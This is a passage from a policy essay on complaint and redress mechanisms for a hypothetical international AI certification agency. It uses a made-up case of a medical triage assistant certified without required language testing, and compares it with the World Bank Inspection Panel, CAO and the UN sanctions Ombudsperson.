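#### Getting anyone to repair the harm

A bank can hold back money, but an AI body would have leverage over a developer only if it controlled something the developer needed, such as a certificate that hospitals required before buying its products. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluation, but they could decline it. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. It also describes the agreement top executives signed at a September meeting with Donald Trump as focused mainly on self-regulation.

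A voluntary evaluator could correct its own mistake but probably could not make an unwilling developer pay for the damage. IFC was in much the same position after it sold its shares in the company behind the Bridge schools.

Finally, the governments in charge would have to accept unwelcome findings. The World Bank Group's directors rejected CAO's conclusion about Cambodian borrowers when they already knew what CAO wanted IFC to do. An AI body's board might find such findings even harder to accept. Governments that host large developers would want to protect them, and some would use those developers' systems in their armed forces. Countries that mostly buy AI might be more willing to listen, but they would probably have less influence.

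On this evidence, the Inspection Panel model would suit a body that funds data centres quite well. It could also suit one that certifies or licenses systems, provided the body had binding rules for its own staff and someone needed its approval. It fits voluntary evaluation less well and standard-setting poorly, and a body that only gives advice does hardly anything a panel could investigate. Certification is the most useful case to examine in detail because it meets enough of the conditions for a complaint to get started, but the complaint could still fail at many points.

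### A hypothetical complaint

The people, numbers and institution in this example are invented. An international agency certifies AI systems for public health services. Its rules require staff to test each system in every language the developer intends to sell it in.

A developer asks an international AI agency to certify an assistant that asks patients about their symptoms by telephone and tells them how urgently they need care. Two health ministries are waiting to buy it. Agency staff test the assistant in English and French, then issue a certificate that also covers a third language. Over the next eight months, it tells some patients who speak that language to wait until morning, even though they need to go to hospital at once. Thirty families in two neighbouring countries say that a relative died or suffered lasting injury. They allege that the agency skipped its own test.

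#### Filing

The families learn about the agency only because a patients' group looks up the assistant in the agency's public register, which lists tests in two languages but a certificate covering three. If the register had listed only the product's name, they would have had no reason to suspect the agency.

Under rules like CAO's, they would only have to describe the harm and its connection to the certified system. Under rules like the Panel's, they would also have to allege a breach and show that they had already contacted the agency's management. The agency might turn away the families in the second country if it read its territorial rule the way the World Bank's Board did in the Rogun case.

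Management has a month to reply. It says the developer supplied its own results for the third language, which staff considered good enough, and that the clinics should have had a nurse check the assistant's advice. Both points might be true, but they are reasons to investigate the complaint and should not prevent it from being accepted.

#### Mediation

The office offers the families talks with the developer and the ministries. The families want help with medical costs, an apology, and for the assistant to be switched off in their language until it works properly. The developer might agree, since a quick settlement would cost less than months of bad publicity. It might also refuse, and the agency could not force it to attend.

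A confidential settlement could leave people in other countries exposed to the same defect, because they might be using the same assistant in the same language. The mediation in Kampala did not create this danger, since nobody in another city would lose a home if Kampala's residents kept the price of their land secret. The parties could reasonably keep the payments private, but the office should insist from the start that the confidentiality agreement not cover information about the defect.

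#### Investigation

Suppose the developer refuses. Investigators first look for a breach, and they find that the agency's log contains no test in the third language and no waiver. The developer's own results may have been honest, but the rules did not let staff substitute them for the test.

Investigators then have to decide what harm the assistant caused. Under the Panel's approach, they would compare what happened to the patients with what would have happened without the project. The patients who called the assistant instead of an ambulance were plainly worse off because of it. Those who lived hours from a doctor may not have been, even though they received the same bad advice, because they might otherwise have waited until morning with no advice.

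To see whether the breach contributed to the harm, investigators run the missing test on an archived copy of the certified version. The assistant misses one urgent case in eight in the third language and one in a hundred in English. The agency's rules set the limit at one in fifty, so if staff had done the test, they would have had to leave the third language off the certificate. One ministry might have bought the assistant anyway. The complaint could still succeed despite this uncertainty if the office, like the Panel, only has to find that the breach contributed to the harm.

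The investigators should disclose the test result before they finish their final report. At the Panel's current time limits, the whole process would take about 13 months, and clinics could keep using the assistant throughout. The Panel can send its Board an urgent warning, but an AI office would need to warn users too.

#### Remedy

The agency does not need anyone's permission to remove the third language from the certificate, warn every registered user, check whether staff skipped tests for other products, or discipline whoever approved the certificate. A single complaint that led to these steps might protect many future patients.

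The thirty families would have a harder time getting compensation. The agency could refuse to certify the developer's next product until the developer had paid them, but this would be a weak threat if ministries could buy uncertified systems. The agency could pay part of the compensation itself if its governments had set money aside. Otherwise the families might get little more than a report confirming that they were right. The banks' record on keeping promises to complainants suggests this is quite likely.

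### When a developer or a government complains

If the agency had instead refused the certificate and the developer believed the refusal was wrong, the complaint would be much simpler. The developer knows about the decision, can afford lawyers and does not have to trace harm through a chain of other organisations. The agency could correct the mistake by testing the system again and issuing the certificate. A government whose hospitals wanted the system could bring a similar complaint.

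This kind of appeal would naturally be created first, because developers and governments, unlike patients, would help negotiate the agency's rules. But if the agency heard only from refused applicants, its examiners would have to defend every refusal and almost never an approval, so approving a doubtful system would become the safer choice for them. The World Bank had a similar problem in the 1980s, when staff advanced by getting loans approved. One office can hear both affected people and refused applicants, as the Green Climate Fund's does.

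#### The sanctions Ombudsperson

The closest existing model for challenging such a refusal comes from the UN Security Council. The Council keeps a list of people and organisations it associates with Al-Qaida or Islamic State. Those listed face an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo, according to a notice reproduced in Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

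In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU's measures against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, because he had had no effective way to contest them. The following year the Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. As with the World Bank in 1993, it probably helped that outsiders controlled something the institution needed, in this case the enforcement of its sanctions in Europe. The Council did not create a court. *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law* (Lang 2021), a case study of the Ombudsperson's office, argues that a court "was never in the cards".

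The Ombudsperson asks governments for their evidence, interviews the person on the list, and sends the Council's sanctions committee a report with a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the committee votes to keep the name or one member takes the matter to the full Council. According to the United Nations, the committee had never overturned a recommendation as of May 2024. World Bank directors, by contrast, can stop a Panel investigation by deciding that a complaint is ineligible.

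Richard Malanjum, a Malaysian judge who then held the post, reported in *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* (Malanjum, 2025) that by March 2025 the committee had decided 105 requests that went through the whole process and granted 72 of them, or 69 per cent. One man whose removal it approved in February 2025 had waited almost 14 months.

That success rate is far higher than the banks', but the cases are very different. A person on the sanctions list only needs the committee to delete a name, while a displaced farmer may need new land, money and the cooperation of a hostile local official. People also had a lawyer in 64 of the 112 requests the office had accepted. The comparison supports using the Ombudsperson as a model for refused licences, but it is much weaker evidence of what the thirty families could expect.

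#### Secret evidence

The Ombudsperson's work is also relevant because much of the evidence comes from intelligence services. The office has 22 agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified information, plus one for a single occasion. Since June 2024, people on the list have received a nearly complete copy of the report, with sensitive passages removed, instead of a summary. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, called the reasons for a recommendation essential to due process. An AI body could treat secret test results similarly.

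Governments do not always cooperate. In the two cases the office completed between late March and late September 2024, seven governments did not answer its requests. An AI office would face the same problem with developers, who have trade secrets and reputations to protect.

The Ombudsperson's review is also narrower than the Panel's. It considers whether there is enough reason to keep someone on the list today, not whether the original listing was justified. An appeal against a refused certificate could work the same way, with staff testing only the current version. This would be quick and might be all the developer cares about, but the agency would not find out whether its examiners had made a mistake the first time.

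#### Weak guarantees

The Ombudsperson's office is influential but rather precarious. In remarks published by the United Nations (2023), the Ombudsperson complained of working on successive contracts with no guarantee of another, and said the post lacked any semblance of security of tenure. In a March 2025 report, Malanjum announced that he would leave that October. He also described delays in translation, a contract that depended on budget approvals, and an interview he had to postpone because the UN had no money for the trip.

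The Council also renews the office for only a few years at a time, currently until 17 June 2027, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024). In 2026 the Council's members could not agree on who should chair its committees, including the one that decides these cases. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) called the resulting gap the longest since 1979 and said it had put significant strain on the committees' work.

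People on the Council's other sanctions lists cannot use the Ombudsperson. They go to a separate official, the Focal Point for delisting, whose role the Council strengthened in 2024 to improve due process, according to a UN budget document. The Council's best protection therefore covers the list that drew the most legal challenges, and an AI body might be tempted to put its own best protection where it faces the most legal challenges.

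### What AI governance already offers

Several laws and proposals would give people harmed by AI some redress, but mostly against developers, users or governments. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its parties to provide effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems, including a way to complain to the competent authorities. The EU's 2024 AI Act lets anyone who believes someone has broken the act complain to a national regulator. It also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems.

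Neither law creates an office where a patient could challenge an international certifier. Guterres has said accountability must reach the companies that build AI, and in July he objected that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" without consent (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*). But the press accounts of his November speeches don't mention a right to complain about the new oversight itself, and Burnham's four principles don't include one.

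A European proposal may be more useful. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

A complaints office could borrow the idea. If staff skipped a required test and the system then failed in a way the test was designed to detect, the office could presume a link unless the agency showed the test would have made no difference. This seems fair, because the agency would have the system, the tests and the experts, while the families would have only their medical records. But the agency would sometimes accept responsibility for harm it could not have prevented.

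### Design choices and their costs

The banks' experience suggests several choices for an AI body that certifies, licenses or funds. These are inferences, and each choice would have drawbacks for the body or its member governments.

| Choice | Experience behind it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a register of decisions, with versions and completed tests | Many people near World Bank projects don't know the Bank is involved | Developers and attackers learn something about the tests |
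| Accept complaints of harm from a single person in any country | The Panel's two-person minimum and the Rogun decision | More complaints, including weak and repeated ones |
| Let the office open cases without a complaint or the board's permission | CAO's investigation of abuse at the Bridge schools | Governments may be less willing to join or to share information |
| Settle disputes about what a rule covers before the investigation, with published reasons | The dispute over Cambodian borrowers | A slower start, and an early chance for the board to narrow the rule |
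| Publish findings by a fixed date, with dangerous details removed | CAO reports that waited months for the Board | Less time to prepare a response, and readers must trust the editing |
| Set aside a capped sum for remedies, paid from certification fees | IFC's refusal to compensate four former Bridge pupils | Careful developers help pay for other people's failures |
| Give the head one long term and a budget for several years | Yearly budgets at the banks and the Ombudsperson's short contracts | Governments find it harder to remove a poor head |

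Easy access would be the most expensive of these. If an AI system with ten million users seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, and all 100 complained separately, this one product would generate more than twice as many complaints as CAO received in fiscal 2025. The office could group similar complaints and investigate them once, but it would still need staff to talk to complainants in many languages and engineers to rerun tests.

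The Ombudsperson's 60-day rule might be more useful than anything in the table. An AI body could let a finding stand unless the board votes to reject it within a fixed period and publishes its reasons. Governments could still overrule a finding, but they would have to do so openly. Some would probably refuse to join on those terms, and the body might have to choose between a strong complaints office and more members.

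### The case against building one

Opponents could object first that complaints would cause delay. Guterres himself says that AI is changing the world faster than institutions can adapt, and an agency that spent its time answering complaints might fall further behind. But a complaint would normally come after the agency had issued the certificate, and nothing requires the agency to suspend the certificate during an investigation. Delay is more likely to come from examiners who repeat unnecessary tests because they fear a complaint. That delay would also harm patients if the system they were waiting for was a good one.

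Leaks are a more serious worry. An investigation gives more people access to trade secrets and perhaps to instructions for getting an AI system to help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Some governments have signed agreements on sharing secrets with the Ombudsperson, an independent office, but most UN members have not. A leaked account of a dangerous capability could also do much more damage than a leaked sanctions file. Investigators could reduce the risk by working on the agency's premises. In many cases they would not need the most dangerous material, because they could check a log to see whether staff completed a test without learning what the test found.

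Companies and governments could also try to use the office against their competitors. A developer might secretly pay for complaints about a rival, and a government might encourage its citizens to complain about another country's systems. The office could require complainants to disclose who is supporting them. It should not dismiss a complaint just because a competitor supported it, since the patient might still have been harmed.

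Keeping developers from gaining influence over the investigators may be harder. Relatively few people know how to evaluate an advanced AI system, and many of them have worked for a large developer or might like to. The World Bank Group's bans on later employment apply to a few senior people who have many other career options. A similar ban on AI engineers could leave the office with nobody competent to hire, but without a ban, investigators could examine companies they hoped to join. The best compromise is probably a shorter ban that covers only the developers involved in an investigator's own cases.

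The remaining objection is that a complaints office could make a weak body look accountable. An agency with no power over developers might point to the office whenever critics asked who protected the public, much as the World Bank Group's mechanisms help defend its legal immunities. Supporters can answer that a finding has some value even without compensation. Hospitals could stop using the system, other regulators could investigate it, and families who sued the developer in a national court might be able to use the report as evidence.

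That answer is convincing for an agency whose certificates people rely on, even if it can't make anyone pay, but much less so for a voluntary evaluator whose governing board can reinterpret the rules after seeing the findings. Such a body would probably help people harmed by AI more if it told them plainly that it couldn't get them compensation, and spent the money on publishing its test records and promptly warning users about incidents.
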